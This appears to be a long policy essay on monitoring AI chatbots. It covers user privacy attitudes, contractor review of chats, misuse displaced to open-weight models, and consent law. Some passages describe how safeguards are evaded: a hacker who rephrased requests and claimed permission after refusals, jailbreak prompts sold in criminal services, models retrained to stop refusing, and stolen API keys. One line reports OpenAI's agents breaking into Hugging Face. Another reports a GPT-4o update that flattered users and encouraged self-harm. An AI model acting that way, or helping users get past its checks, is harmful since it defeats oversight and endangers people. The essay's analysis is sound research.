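*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu et al., 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, 82 percent of whom considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, the users doubted that their own conversations would stay private. Yet 47 percent had discussed their health with ChatGPT, 35 percent their finances and 27 percent their mental health.

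The researchers also asked what access people would give a chatbot in exchange for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. On average, participants were unwilling to share their email, search history or devices, but fairly willing to share their chatbot history, with an average score of 61 out of 100. Many users would apparently accept monitoring of what they type into a chatbot as a condition of access, but not monitoring of their other activity. This matters for AI agents, which often need access to email.

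Records of real conversations confirm that people disclose a lot. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of more than 1,000 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About 35 percent of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information. The participants had agreed to share their entire history for money, so they were probably less concerned about privacy than most people, and the histories leave out anything they chose not to type.

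There are some hints of holding back:

- Chatbot users tend to share details of their health and habits but withhold direct identifiers, according to earlier research that *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) summarises.
- People who run AI models on their own computers report sharing most kinds of personal data more often than users of hosted chatbots do. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes this finding, from a survey of 422 people by Zufferey and colleagues, as consistent with a greater sense of control. But people who can set up their own model may differ in other ways.
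- In an experiment with 188 people, *Disclose with Care* (2026) tested what happens when participants can edit the transcript after a chatbot has interviewed them on a sensitive topic. Those who had an AI tool to help them edit left in less identifying information. What people type in the moment may therefore be more than they want to share.

These studies are thin evidence about monitoring because none compares what the same people told a chatbot before and after learning that someone might read it. An AI company could run Penney's comparison on its own logs, using a week when its monitoring was in the news, and publish the totals without revealing any conversations.

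Surveys of users may also understate the problem, because the people who worry most may never have signed up. According to the summary of earlier research on chatbot memory, users have fewer privacy concerns than non-users. Some of that difference may come from people who lost trust before they ever used a chatbot.

### Project Lily

Many people seem to have been unaware that strangers might read their chats for reasons unrelated to safety. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on 14 September 2026, reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full, and rate the chatbot's replies. The aim was to improve the model, for example by making it flatter people less.

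The contractors did not see usernames, and OpenAI first ran a filter to remove personal information, but the company acknowledged that sensitive details could still get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that reviewers could see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for before and where they might live. OpenAI warns on its page about the filter that the tool can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context.

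Even a perfect filter would leave clues about who wrote a message. A message from the only paediatrician on a small island could identify its writer without naming anyone. After Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users described themselves, an AI model could still often infer a user's country from the remaining messages. It also made many mistakes, such as misidentifying half of the women as men.

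OpenAI discloses in its policy that a limited number of authorised staff and service providers may access conversations for purposes including improving its models, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). Users can opt out of having their chats improve the models. But when Cox asked where OpenAI told users that humans might read their chats, the company did not answer. It pointed to a help page only after he published the story. Google, by contrast, includes a line in Gemini saying that humans review some saved chats.

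A person who worked with the prompts told Cox that users probably wouldn't imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations. That seems likely, even when a policy permits it. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites a study by Malki and colleagues in which few people used chatbots' privacy controls, and many misunderstood what opting out of training or deleting data would do.

### Whether users separate safety from reuse

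Project Lily runs separately from the OpenAI teams that look for threats of harm. Its contractors rate ordinary replies and, unlike the safety reviewers, don't decide whether to ban a user or call the police. An innocent user therefore has less to fear from Project Lily, but may be more surprised by it, because she has done nothing to attract attention.

Tran and colleagues provide some evidence on whether users care about this distinction. They showed each participant 30 short descriptions of someone receiving the participant's ChatGPT conversations, and randomly varied the recipient, the purpose and the safeguards. Participants rated how appropriate each use was from 0 to 100.

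The purpose of the monitoring made no detectable difference. People rated monitoring to fight terrorism, study the risks of AI or train future models about the same as monitoring to improve the user experience. The estimate for fighting terrorism is precise enough that a benefit of more than about one point is unlikely.

Uses that the company had not told people about scored about four points lower than uses for which it had asked their consent. Leaving in personal information lowered the score by another two points. Uses scored almost as well when the company told people about the collection as when it asked for their consent, so most of the benefit seems to have come from knowing. Even with consent and every safeguard, the average score was only about 41, below the neutral point of 50.

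These results may not apply to an AI company's own monitoring, because the descriptions were about sharing with another organisation, such as a hospital or a government agency. Some participants may also have skimmed the descriptions, since seven details changed each time.

The purpose of monitoring may affect people's behaviour more than it affects these ratings. After the Snowden leaks, Americans cut back on searches that might get them in trouble with the government, but not on those that might get them in trouble with a friend. If chatbot users respond the same way, safety monitoring would mostly discourage messages that a reviewer could mistake for a threat, such as a novelist's questions about guns or a teenager's account of violent thoughts. Reusing messages for training might instead discourage embarrassing confessions.

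Monitoring for one purpose can also damage trust in monitoring for another. A user who learns that contractors read chats to improve the product may doubt a later promise to keep data only for safety. General Motors drivers had a similar experience when their Smart Driver data reached insurers. Distrust can also spread between companies. The Target breach, for example, seems to have made drivers less willing to accept their insurer's tracking.

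### Reasons to expect less damage

Monitoring can also make a service more trustworthy. If an AI company warns a customer that someone is using her account with a stolen login, she can see how monitoring helped her. The large banks that helped design Anthropic's newer safeguards get such alerts, but they also got control over their stored data, so their interest doesn't show that the alerts alone raised trust.

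Most monitoring for misuse protects people other than the user being monitored. If a company scans users' chats for signs of bomb-making, they will probably never learn of an attack the scanning prevented, but they may well hear about an innocent person it flagged. The company could partly correct this imbalance by publishing how many attacks it stopped and how many stolen accounts it returned to their owners.

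Another objection is that people keep using services they say they distrust, so their worries can't matter much. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users two weeks after the Project Lily story, compared with about 900 million for ChatGPT in February. There was clearly no mass exit, although two weeks is a short time and new users can hide departures.

Researchers call the gap between people's stated worries about privacy and their behaviour the privacy paradox. In a study of people who used chatbots for mental health, *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), participants advised others to read privacy policies and adjust their settings but rarely did so themselves. The paper notes that the law scholar Daniel Solove considers "paradox" too simple a description of behaviour that depends heavily on context.

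A woman who finds a lump at two in the morning may think her question is very private and still ask a chatbot, because she would otherwise have to wait days for a doctor. By asking, she shows that she values an answer more than she fears exposure, but not that she trusts the company or would choose the same terms if a more private service were equally good.

### When trust is likely to fall

People are most likely to grow worried when they discover monitoring or reuse that nobody clearly told them about, especially if the records still identify them. The survey by Tran and colleagues supports this, and the reaction to Project Lily fits it. Clear notice should soften the reaction, though probably not by much for people who dislike the practice itself.

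Users are more likely to hold back when whoever monitors them can punish them and innocent messages can look suspicious. Hearing that someone was wrongly flagged makes this worse, because it shows users that good intentions may not protect them. Studies of online behavior after the Snowden revelations suggest that people looked up a few subjects modestly less, though the studies disagree about how long the drop lasted. Even a modest average drop could do serious harm if it falls on people who would otherwise have asked for help.

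People will mostly leave a service when they understand its terms, have a lot to lose and can find an acceptable alternative. Some businesses that refused Anthropic's 30-day retention rule met all three conditions, because they had lawyers to read the terms, confidential files to protect and older models to use. An individual who dislikes the terms may find that rival chatbots have similar ones. In March 2026, according to S&P Global, both OpenAI and Anthropic trained on consumers' conversations unless the consumers opted out. An individual who finds no better terms elsewhere is more likely to keep using the chatbot and tell it less than to leave.

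## When risky activity moves to unmonitored channels

A user who leaves a monitored service may continue the same activity where fewer people, or none, are watching. This is called displacement. A law firm that turns down Anthropic's terms will probably do the same work with another model. A criminal can switch too, and the company that used to monitor him then learns nothing about what he does next.

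Critics of monitoring schemes often say that the worst users will go elsewhere. The strength of this objection depends on how many leave and how much harm they can do on other channels.

### A simple model of displacement

The numbers in this model are invented. Suppose misuse of a service does 1 unit of harm a year when nobody monitors it. The provider then starts monitoring, which stops a share *m* of the harm from misusers who stay. A share *d* of them leave, and each leaver does *r* times the original harm elsewhere. Total harm becomes:

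(1 − d)(1 − m) + dr

Suppose misusers do 1 unit of harm in total without monitoring. With monitoring, 40 percent of them leave, and the harm from those who stay falls by 60 percent, to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 units. If the leavers do half as much harm as before, they add 0.20, and the total is 0.44. If they do twice as much, they add 0.80, and the total is 1.04, slightly worse than with no monitoring. The break-even point is r = 1.9, where the leavers do 1.9 times as much harm as before.

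Monitoring leaves total harm unchanged when r = 1 + m(1 − d)/d. Here d is the share of misusers who move to an alternative, m is the share of harm that monitoring prevents among those who stay, and r is how harmful the alternative is relative to the original service without monitoring. The second term is positive as long as monitoring stops some harm and some misusers stay, so monitoring can backfire only if the alternative is more dangerous than the original service was without monitoring.

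| Share who leave (with m = 0.6) | How harmful leavers must become for monitoring to backfire |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4 times as harmful as before |
| 40% | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 1.15 times |
| 100% | Any increase at all |

Displacement can still undo much of the benefit. If the people who leave do as much harm as before, total harm is 0.64, compared with 0.40 if everyone had stayed.

It can also make stricter monitoring worse than moderate monitoring. Suppose the provider tightens its checks so that they stop 80 percent of the harm from misusers who stay, but 60 percent of misusers now leave. With r = 1, total harm rises from 0.64 to 0.68. The provider would see its monitor catching a larger share of the misuse on its service and might conclude that total harm was falling.

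The model assumes all misusers are equally harmful. If the 5 percent who leave did half the harm, *d* is really 0.5. Skilled criminals probably find it easiest to switch, so counting departed accounts would tend to understate how much harm moves elsewhere. Other misusers may stay and change their methods, as truck drivers did when a device began recording their hours, which lowers *m*. The model also leaves out the burden of monitoring on honest users.

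### Does crime just move down the street?

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades because the same objection applies to locks, street lights and cameras. In *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2017, first published in 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the 574 observations of possible side effects. In 27 percent, crime also fell outside the measure's target, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

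In thirteen of the studies, the reviewers could compare the crime that moved elsewhere with the crime that the measure prevented. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the reduction.

The 26 percent is how often researchers saw any displacement, not the share of crime that moved, so it is not an estimate of *d*. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing treats the numbers as only a general guide, because many of the studies were too weakly designed to settle the question. Still, other reviews reached similar conclusions. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* found diffusion more likely than displacement, and *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, which covered 43 studies of larger areas, found that displacement was not common.

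One likely reason is that a burglar doesn't know exactly where the extra patrols stop, so he may avoid the next street too. He may also know his own neighbourhood much better than any other. Neither reason applies well to software. Someone who runs an AI model on his own computer knows that its developer can't monitor him, and he can download the model at home.

Switching services takes online criminals some time and effort. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a series of police takedowns of criminal malware services. Customers of the disrupted services moved to one called Rhadamanthys, until police disrupted that as well in November 2025. Replacements were available, but the criminals had to rebuild their attacks around them.

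### Age checks on adult websites

Since 2023, 25 US states have required pornography websites to verify that visitors are adults, for example with a government ID. Visitors could easily avoid these checks because some of the largest sites ignored the laws.

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used Google searches to measure the response to state age-verification laws. It compared each state that had a law with a mix of states without one, weighted to match that state's earlier search patterns. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51 percent. Searches for the largest site that did not comply had risen by 48.1 percent, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another state or country, had risen by 23.6 percent. The published version, *Age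 Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), reports the same figures.

Like the study of Google searches after the Snowden leaks, this one had only relative figures, so a 48 percent rise for one site and a 51 percent fall for another may represent different numbers of people. A VPN user may also appear in the data as being in a different state.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided both problems by using a panel of about 550,000 internet users who had installed tracking software, usually in return for something like a free program. The software recorded how long they spent on each site, whether or not they used a VPN. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites:

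- 50 were on sites that never complied, so nothing changed;
- 30 continued on the restricted sites, apparently through VPNs;
- 10 moved to sites that had not complied;
- 10 stopped.

The laws therefore affected only half the activity, and about 80 percent of that half continued in some form. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a check at the most visible provider will end an activity.

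However, it probably exaggerates how people respond to an identity check. Pornhub, the largest site, mostly blocked whole states instead of checking ages, so adults who were willing to show ID couldn't do so. The panel also contained only adults, whom the laws were not meant to stop, and it didn't record private browsing.

Brown and colleagues' data also bear on *r*. The researchers found no meaningful shift to sites outside the top 25, although opponents of age checks warn that the checks push people towards obscure sites with pirated or illegal material. Almost everyone who switched went to two large, well-known competitors. VPNs may be a bigger concern. The Phoenix Center, a US think tank, warns that some, especially free ones, carry serious privacy and security risks. Someone who uses a VPN to avoid showing ID to a website may route all their browsing through a company they know even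 less about.

Britain has required effective age checks since July 2025, with somewhat better results. Communications regulator Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) tracked 58 pornography sites. Visits fell sharply at sites that introduced checks. Visits to the 17 sites without checks stayed broadly stable overall, although 10 of those sites grew, one from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to around 25,000.

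Pornhub reported a 77 percent fall in UK visitors, but a security researcher told the BBC that some of those visitors had not left and were now counted as foreign traffic. According to Ofcom estimates that Jain reports in *UK Age Verification Witnesses Boost in VPN Usage*, daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 before the age checks to 1.5 million in mid-August, then fell to 900,000 in November. Over half of the initial increase had gone within three months, so a study done in the first few weeks of a new rule could overstate how many people will keep evading it.

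Ofcom also tracked the browsing of a panel of children aged 8 to 14. Eight percent visited a pornography site in a month, and half of that group visited only sites with age checks. But nearly half of the pornography sites the children visited had no checks. Ofcom concludes that the checks work on individual services but not yet across the sector, because users move to sites without them.

The regulator can reduce this displacement by leaving users fewer sites without checks to move to. It has opened investigations into the providers of 88 adult services, and 73 percent of those services have since added checks or blocked British users. This works for websites because they need a continuing operator, whom the regulator can fine, but a downloaded AI model doesn't need one.

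### Prescription records and illegal opioids

Opioids are a case where the unmonitored alternative is much more dangerous. US states keep databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs so that doctors can see whether a patient is already getting painkillers from several other doctors. In a 2018 study of Medicare patients, Thomas Buchmueller and Colleen Carey found that these databases reduced signs of misuse in states that required doctors to check them, but had no effect where checking was optional.

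A patient whose doctor refuses another prescription may turn to a dealer. David Fink and colleagues reviewed the research on prescription-monitoring databases in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2018. They found weak evidence that the databases reduced fatal overdoses, but three of the six studies that looked at heroin overdoses found an increase after a database was introduced.

This is an example of a high *r*. Pharmacy pills have a known strength, while someone who buys heroin can't tell how strong it is or what the dealer has mixed into it. A person dependent on opioids also can't easily give up and do something else, unlike a person who encounters an age check on a website.

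The clearest evidence concerns a change to a pill rather than monitoring. In 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a widely misused painkiller, made the tablets harder to crush and inject. In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019), William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power estimate that the change led to one additional heroin death for each death it prevented. In the model's terms, total harm stayed at about 1. Heroin markets were changing for other reasons at the time, so the paper may attribute too much to the new pill. Even so, it shows that making a controlled source safer can fail to reduce total deaths if an uncontrolled one is deadly enough.

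Age checks and opioids differ in both *d* and *r*, so neither can simply be used to predict what AI users will do. They do suggest that anyone planning to monitor AI should first study the unmonitored channels users might move to.

### The open-weight alternative

Open-weight models are the main unmonitored alternative for AI misuse. Their developers can't monitor them centrally, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Closed models run on the provider's computers, so every request passes through the provider's filters. A developer can release filters with an open model, but anyone who runs the model can switch them off.

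Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and people have already published thousands of text models altered this way. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

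Use of open-weight models can sometimes be monitored. The largest ones need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company, which could check their prompts. But different companies can host the same model, and someone who wants to misuse it can look for one that doesn't check.

Whether moving to an open model makes a misuser more dangerous depends first on how capable the model is. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open-weight model's score on a broad set of tests and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, matched the level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached in September. Labs may have stronger unreleased models, but an ordinary misuser can't get those.

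The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that in October the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the gap at four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap has widened since July. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

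A gap in months doesn't translate directly into a value for *r*, because *r* depends on the task. A fraudster who wants convincing emails in ten languages can do about as well with an open model, where nobody can close his account, so his *r* is probably about 1 or a little higher. If a hacker needs to find a flaw that only the strongest closed models can find, his *r* is close to zero until an open model catches up.

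Open models can already do some dangerous tasks. When Firefox's developers publish a security fix in the browser's code, they reveal the flaw to anyone who reads it, and the fix can take a while to reach users. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The model was six months behind, but that would not have protected a user who clicked on a malicious link.

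Cost also matters, and the evidence on it is mixed. Open models are much cheaper to run than closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. But in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that running and retraining the largest models takes so much computing power and skill that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Z.AI, which helped write the framework, makes the GLM models and so has an interest in that conclusion. A misuser with an ordinary gaming computer has to wait longer for a capable model, though perhaps not very long. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the best available models within a year.

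Monitoring the strongest closed models therefore gives software companies time to find and repair flaws with those models before an unmonitored model of similar ability is available to everyone. A gap of six or seven months in cybersecurity is long enough to fix many browsers, but probably not to replace a hospital's old computers.

Monitoring still reduces total harm after open models catch up. Suppose, in the original example, that *r* is 0.2 while open models lag behind and 1.2 afterwards. Total harm is 0.32 in the first period and 0.72 in the second, still well below the unmonitored level of 1. Monitoring would backfire only if an open model made the leavers nearly twice as harmful as they had been with an unmonitored closed one.

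In a few areas, risky activity might move to unmonitored channels. A criminal can retrain an open model for a single purpose and share the result, and no provider has a log for the police to request. Casper and colleagues note that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. AI companies already can't monitor much of this activity, and stricter checks on closed models will do little about it.

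Developers and governments could also make open models less dangerous. Casper and colleagues discuss removing hazardous material, such as some research on pathogens, from a model's training data, which makes the knowledge harder to restore by retraining. This seems less promising for hacking, because defenders need the same skills. Governments have mostly held back. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review of new models has so far not covered open ones, and according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington "debated a ban and declined it". There are good reasons for restraint. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself.

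### Which models do misusers choose?

If monitoring drives misusers away, they should be rare on the models with the strictest monitoring. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) seems to fit. It describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, run by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors and others. These operations used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved the Fable or Mythos models, to which the 30-day retention rule applies, and it was a case of illicit distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

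Monitoring may have put the others off, but there are at least four other explanations.

The simplest explanation is that Fable 5 was available for only about nine weeks of the nine-month period, because of its June launch and the export order that followed.

Anthropic points to safeguards, which it says greatly reduce the newer models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. A hacker who tried Fable, got refusals and went back to Opus was reacting to the refusals, and might not have known or cared how long Anthropic kept his prompts.

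Misusers may also not have needed the strongest models, since older ones were good enough for many attacks. Distillation is the exception because it aims to copy the most capable model available, and it was the only kind of misuse that turned up on the newer models.

Anthropic may have missed some misuse. Its report also covers only the most notable and novel cases, so it can't show how common misuse was on any model.

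Criminals linked to a group called ShinyHunters stole AI access keys from companies they had broken into, and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To the provider, this activity appears to come from a legitimate customer. This kind of displacement stays within the monitored service, and an identity check at sign-up won't stop it.

Even if strict monitoring pushed misusers from Fable to Opus, that would be a fairly good outcome, because Opus is less capable and Anthropic can still see what they do there. But Anthropic's report can't show how many went to another company or to an open model. Every provider sees misuse only on its own services, so a fall in detected cases could mean that misusers gave up or that they moved elsewhere.

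Evidence from the criminals' side avoids this blind spot. Uren describes how security researchers at OALABS obtained the working files of a hacker who had broken into at least 14 companies. The hacker was not very skilled, and had even edited his CV on the server he launched his attacks from. He could have used an open model but relied on two monitored ones, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

The hacker had little reason to leave GPT-5.2 or Opus. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request less aggressively, stressed that he had permission to test the company's security, and carried on. The files show only his side, so they wouldn't include any alerts the AI companies kept internal.

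Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on a user's own machine. If so, the hacker's choice of a monitored model is better explained by weak checks than by loyalty to closed models. Few misusers will leave a service that hardly gets in their way. A company that makes its checks more effective should expect *d* to rise along with *m*, and it can't assume that today's misusers will stay.

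Research on criminal marketplaces also finds both choices. *Malla*, a 2024 USENIX Security paper by Zilong Lin and colleagues, examined 212 malicious AI services that criminals were selling to each other. Some ran on uncensored models. Others used well-known companies' closed models through the ordinary API, with prompts designed to get past the safeguards. The researchers found 182 such prompts. Open models were much weaker then, so the balance may have shifted since.

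These studies show that *d* is neither zero nor one, but nobody has a good estimate of it. Police forces could help produce one by recording which AI models they find on seized computers and publishing the totals each year. A rise in the share of open models after a company tightened its monitoring would be much better evidence of displacement than anything a single provider can observe.

### Unapproved AI at work

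Honest people also move to unmonitored channels, and they are easier to push away because a small inconvenience may be enough. Money transfer companies that had done nothing wrong lost their bank accounts and turned to carrying cash. Similarly, an office employee may avoid the AI tool her employer provides and use her own.

Risky activity often seems to move to unmonitored channels. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne worked with the accounting firm KPMG to survey more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Almost half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, such as putting sensitive company information into free public tools. More than half said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own.

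The survey doesn't show that monitoring caused this. Many employers had no approved tool, or had one worse than the free alternative. But people who want to hide their AI use have a motive to avoid a tool whose logs their manager can read. An employee who wants help with a task she was supposed to know how to do can use an AI tool on her phone instead.

She means no harm, but the move can still cause it. If she pastes a customer's medical details into the approved tool, a contract limits what the AI company may do with them, and her employer has a record if something goes wrong. If she pastes them into a personal account, the AI company may train on them unless she has opted out, and her employer won't know that the information has left the company.

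The same model applies here, with leaked information as the harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that monitoring prevents 30 percent of leaks on the approved tool but drives 20 percent of the risky use to personal accounts. Monitoring backfires if that use leaks more than 2.2 times as much on personal accounts, which is plausible given how different the contracts are. A company that monitors its AI tool to protect confidential data could then have more leaks, from employees who were trying to avoid embarrassment rather than detection.

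If an employer blocks other AI sites on office computers, employees can still reach them on their phones. It is probably better to make the approved tool good enough that people prefer it, and to promise that managers won't see ordinary use. An employer could test the effect of this promise by introducing it in some departments first and comparing how much each department uses the approved tool. If use rises where the promise applies, some employees had probably been taking their questions elsewhere.

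When honest users move to unmonitored channels, the move is sometimes harmless or even useful. Tse and colleagues list privacy among the benefits of open-weight models, since a hospital or law firm can run one on its own premises without sending its files to anyone. A firm that moves confidential work to such a model because it dislikes a provider's retention rule may be protecting its clients better than before, though it gives up some capability and monitoring that might have alerted it to a stolen login. But to the AI company, the firm's departure looks the same as a criminal's, so a count of lost customers can't show whether monitoring has driven away criminals or legitimate users.

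## When agreeing to be monitored counts as consent

A law firm that moves its confidential work to a model on its own computers has refused a provider's terms and can keep working. Most people who stay with a monitored service would find it much harder to refuse, but companies treat their click on "accept" as permission.

Consent matters because it can make an otherwise wrongful act acceptable. If a car's owner agrees to let her neighbour take it, he is borrowing the car rather than stealing it. For her consent to count, she has to know roughly what she is agreeing to, be capable of deciding, be free to refuse, and be able to change her mind.

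A chatbot user who doesn't know that strangers may read her conversations hasn't agreed to it in any useful sense. A ten-year-old, or an adult in the middle of a psychotic episode, can click "agree" without being able to weigh what it means. Changing one's mind can also come too late, because people have few if any ways to correct or delete their data once a developer has trained a model on it (King and Saade, 2026, *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*).

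Philosophers disagree most about freedom to refuse, especially when refusing would leave someone badly off.

### Offers to people with no good alternative

Suppose one insurer charges everyone $800 and then offers tracked drivers $720. Another raises its ordinary premium from $800 to $880 and lets tracked drivers keep the old price. Declining tracking costs $80 more than accepting it at both companies, but the first proposal looks like an offer and the second looks more like a threat.

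Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) explains why. In his account, a proposal coerces someone only if she has no reasonable alternative to accepting it and the other party was wrong to make it. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave her worse off than a baseline, which is roughly what she was entitled to expect. A driver who declines at the first insurer is no worse off than before, but at the second she is $80 worse off, so whether the second proposal is a threat depends on whether she was entitled to the old price. If careful drivers have left the untracked pool and its average cost has risen, the insurer can argue that she wasn't.

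Desperate people can still consent. A patient who will die unless a surgeon amputates her leg has no reasonable alternative, but the surgeon does nothing wrong by offering to operate.

In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), Serena Olsaretti starts from the person's options instead. She argues that a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. She imagines a woman who lives in a city in the middle of a desert. Nobody would stop her leaving, but she would die on the way, so she doesn't stay voluntarily. Another woman lives behind an electric fence in a city that has everything she wants, and she has never wished to leave. She stays voluntarily, although she couldn't get out if she tried.

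These accounts disagree about a warehouse worker who lives in a town with no other jobs and whose employer installs cameras. If the employer was entitled to install them, it has not coerced her by Wertheimer's standard, and her signature on the consent form counts as consent. By Olsaretti's standard, she signed because she couldn't afford to lose her job, so she didn't sign voluntarily, unless she would have been happy to work under cameras anyway. The cameras might still be justified, perhaps because they prevent accidents, but the employer would have to argue for that rather than rely on the signed form.

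The better account depends on what the employer wants the signature to prove. If it only wants to show that it didn't coerce anyone, Wertheimer's test is the right one. But companies usually cite consent to justify collecting the data at all, and a choice that someone made for lack of a better option is a poor justification.

Both accounts are hard to apply. Wertheimer's requires a prior view of what people are entitled to, which is often what is in dispute. Olsaretti's requires a standard for what counts as acceptable, and it depends on people's motives, which a company can't see.

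### Whether the data goes where people expect

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, thinks consent gets too much attention. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that people expect information to move in ways that suit the setting. To judge whether it does, she looks at whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it moves. A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's lump, but telling her employer would violate her privacy, even if she had signed a form allowing it.

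Consent is only one of the terms on which information can be shared. A doctor who has to report an infectious disease to a health authority does so without the patient's permission, and most people accept this as appropriate in that setting.

Nissenbaum has also pointed out that a privacy notice short enough for people to read leaves out the details that matter, and that almost nobody reads a notice that includes them. A company therefore can't fix uninformed consent just by writing a longer policy.

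Her approach helps with chatbots because the same message can go to different recipients for different purposes. Software may check it for signs of a planned attack, a contractor may rate the reply, and an advertiser may pay to reach people with a certain illness. A single "accept" button doesn't let users agree to some of these uses and refuse others.

Nobody has settled what kind of setting a chatbot is. Users treat it as a search engine, a doctor, a colleague and a diary, sometimes in the same evening, and each has its own rules. People can also come to expect whatever companies do for long enough. Nissenbaum responds that people should judge a practice by the purposes of the setting as well as by custom. If leaks lead patients to stop telling doctors the truth, medicine works badly, even if patients have come to expect the leaks.

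### What European law requires

The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. According to Recital 42, one of the law's explanatory notes, consent is not free if someone can't refuse or withdraw it without detriment.

Article 7(4) of the GDPR comes close to a rule on conditional monitoring. Anyone judging whether consent is free must take "utmost account" of whether a company made its service conditional on data processing that the service doesn't need. A map app needs a user's location to give her directions, and her contract with the company covers that use. If the company refuses to provide directions unless she also lets it sell her location history, her consent to the sale is presumed not to be free under Recital 43. Under the same recital, separate purposes should have separate consent, and consent should not be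 used where one side has much more power than the other.

Employment is the standard example of unequal power. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, said in its 2020 guidelines that employers should not rely on consent for most of the data they process about staff, because an employee can rarely refuse without fearing the consequences. The guidelines allow exceptions. If a film crew is coming to an office, for example, the employer can ask the people who sit there for consent, as long as anyone who refuses gets an equivalent desk elsewhere and suffers no penalty. Few kinds of workplace monitoring offer employees a comparable alternative.

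European employers can still monitor staff, but they need another legal basis. The GDPR lists six in all, including a legal duty and "legitimate interests", which a company can use only if the person's rights don't outweigh its own interests.

Courts can judge monitoring by tests other than consent, as they did in the case of Bogdan Bărbulescu. A Romanian company fired him after recording messages he had sent to his brother and fiancée from an account meant for customers. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy. They had not established whether the company told him beforehand how extensively it would monitor him, whether it had a good enough reason to do so, or whether something less intrusive would have worked.

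### The dispute over "consent or pay"

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has been testing how far a company can go in making consent a condition of access. In November 2023 it gave European users a choice between letting Meta use their data for personalised advertising and paying about €10 a month for a version without ads.

Meta had some support for this from the EU's highest court, which said in July 2023 that users who refuse should be offered, "if necessary for an appropriate fee, an equivalent alternative". The EDPB's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024) nevertheless concluded that large platforms which offer only a choice between consenting and paying will, in most cases, not get valid consent. A fee can push people towards agreeing, and people who refuse both options lose a service that may be central to their social or working life and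 that their friends still use.

The EDPB suggested a third, free option with ads that need little or no personal data. For example, a page about hiking could carry ads for boots, or ads could match topics that users pick from a list.

Wertheimer's baselines help explain the argument. If users start with no right to a free social network, Meta made them an offer by adding a paid version, since they could still go without the network. The EDPB accepts that platforms don't have to offer free services, but it says data protection is a fundamental right that companies should not turn into a paid feature. If users start with that right, Meta was charging them for a right they already had.

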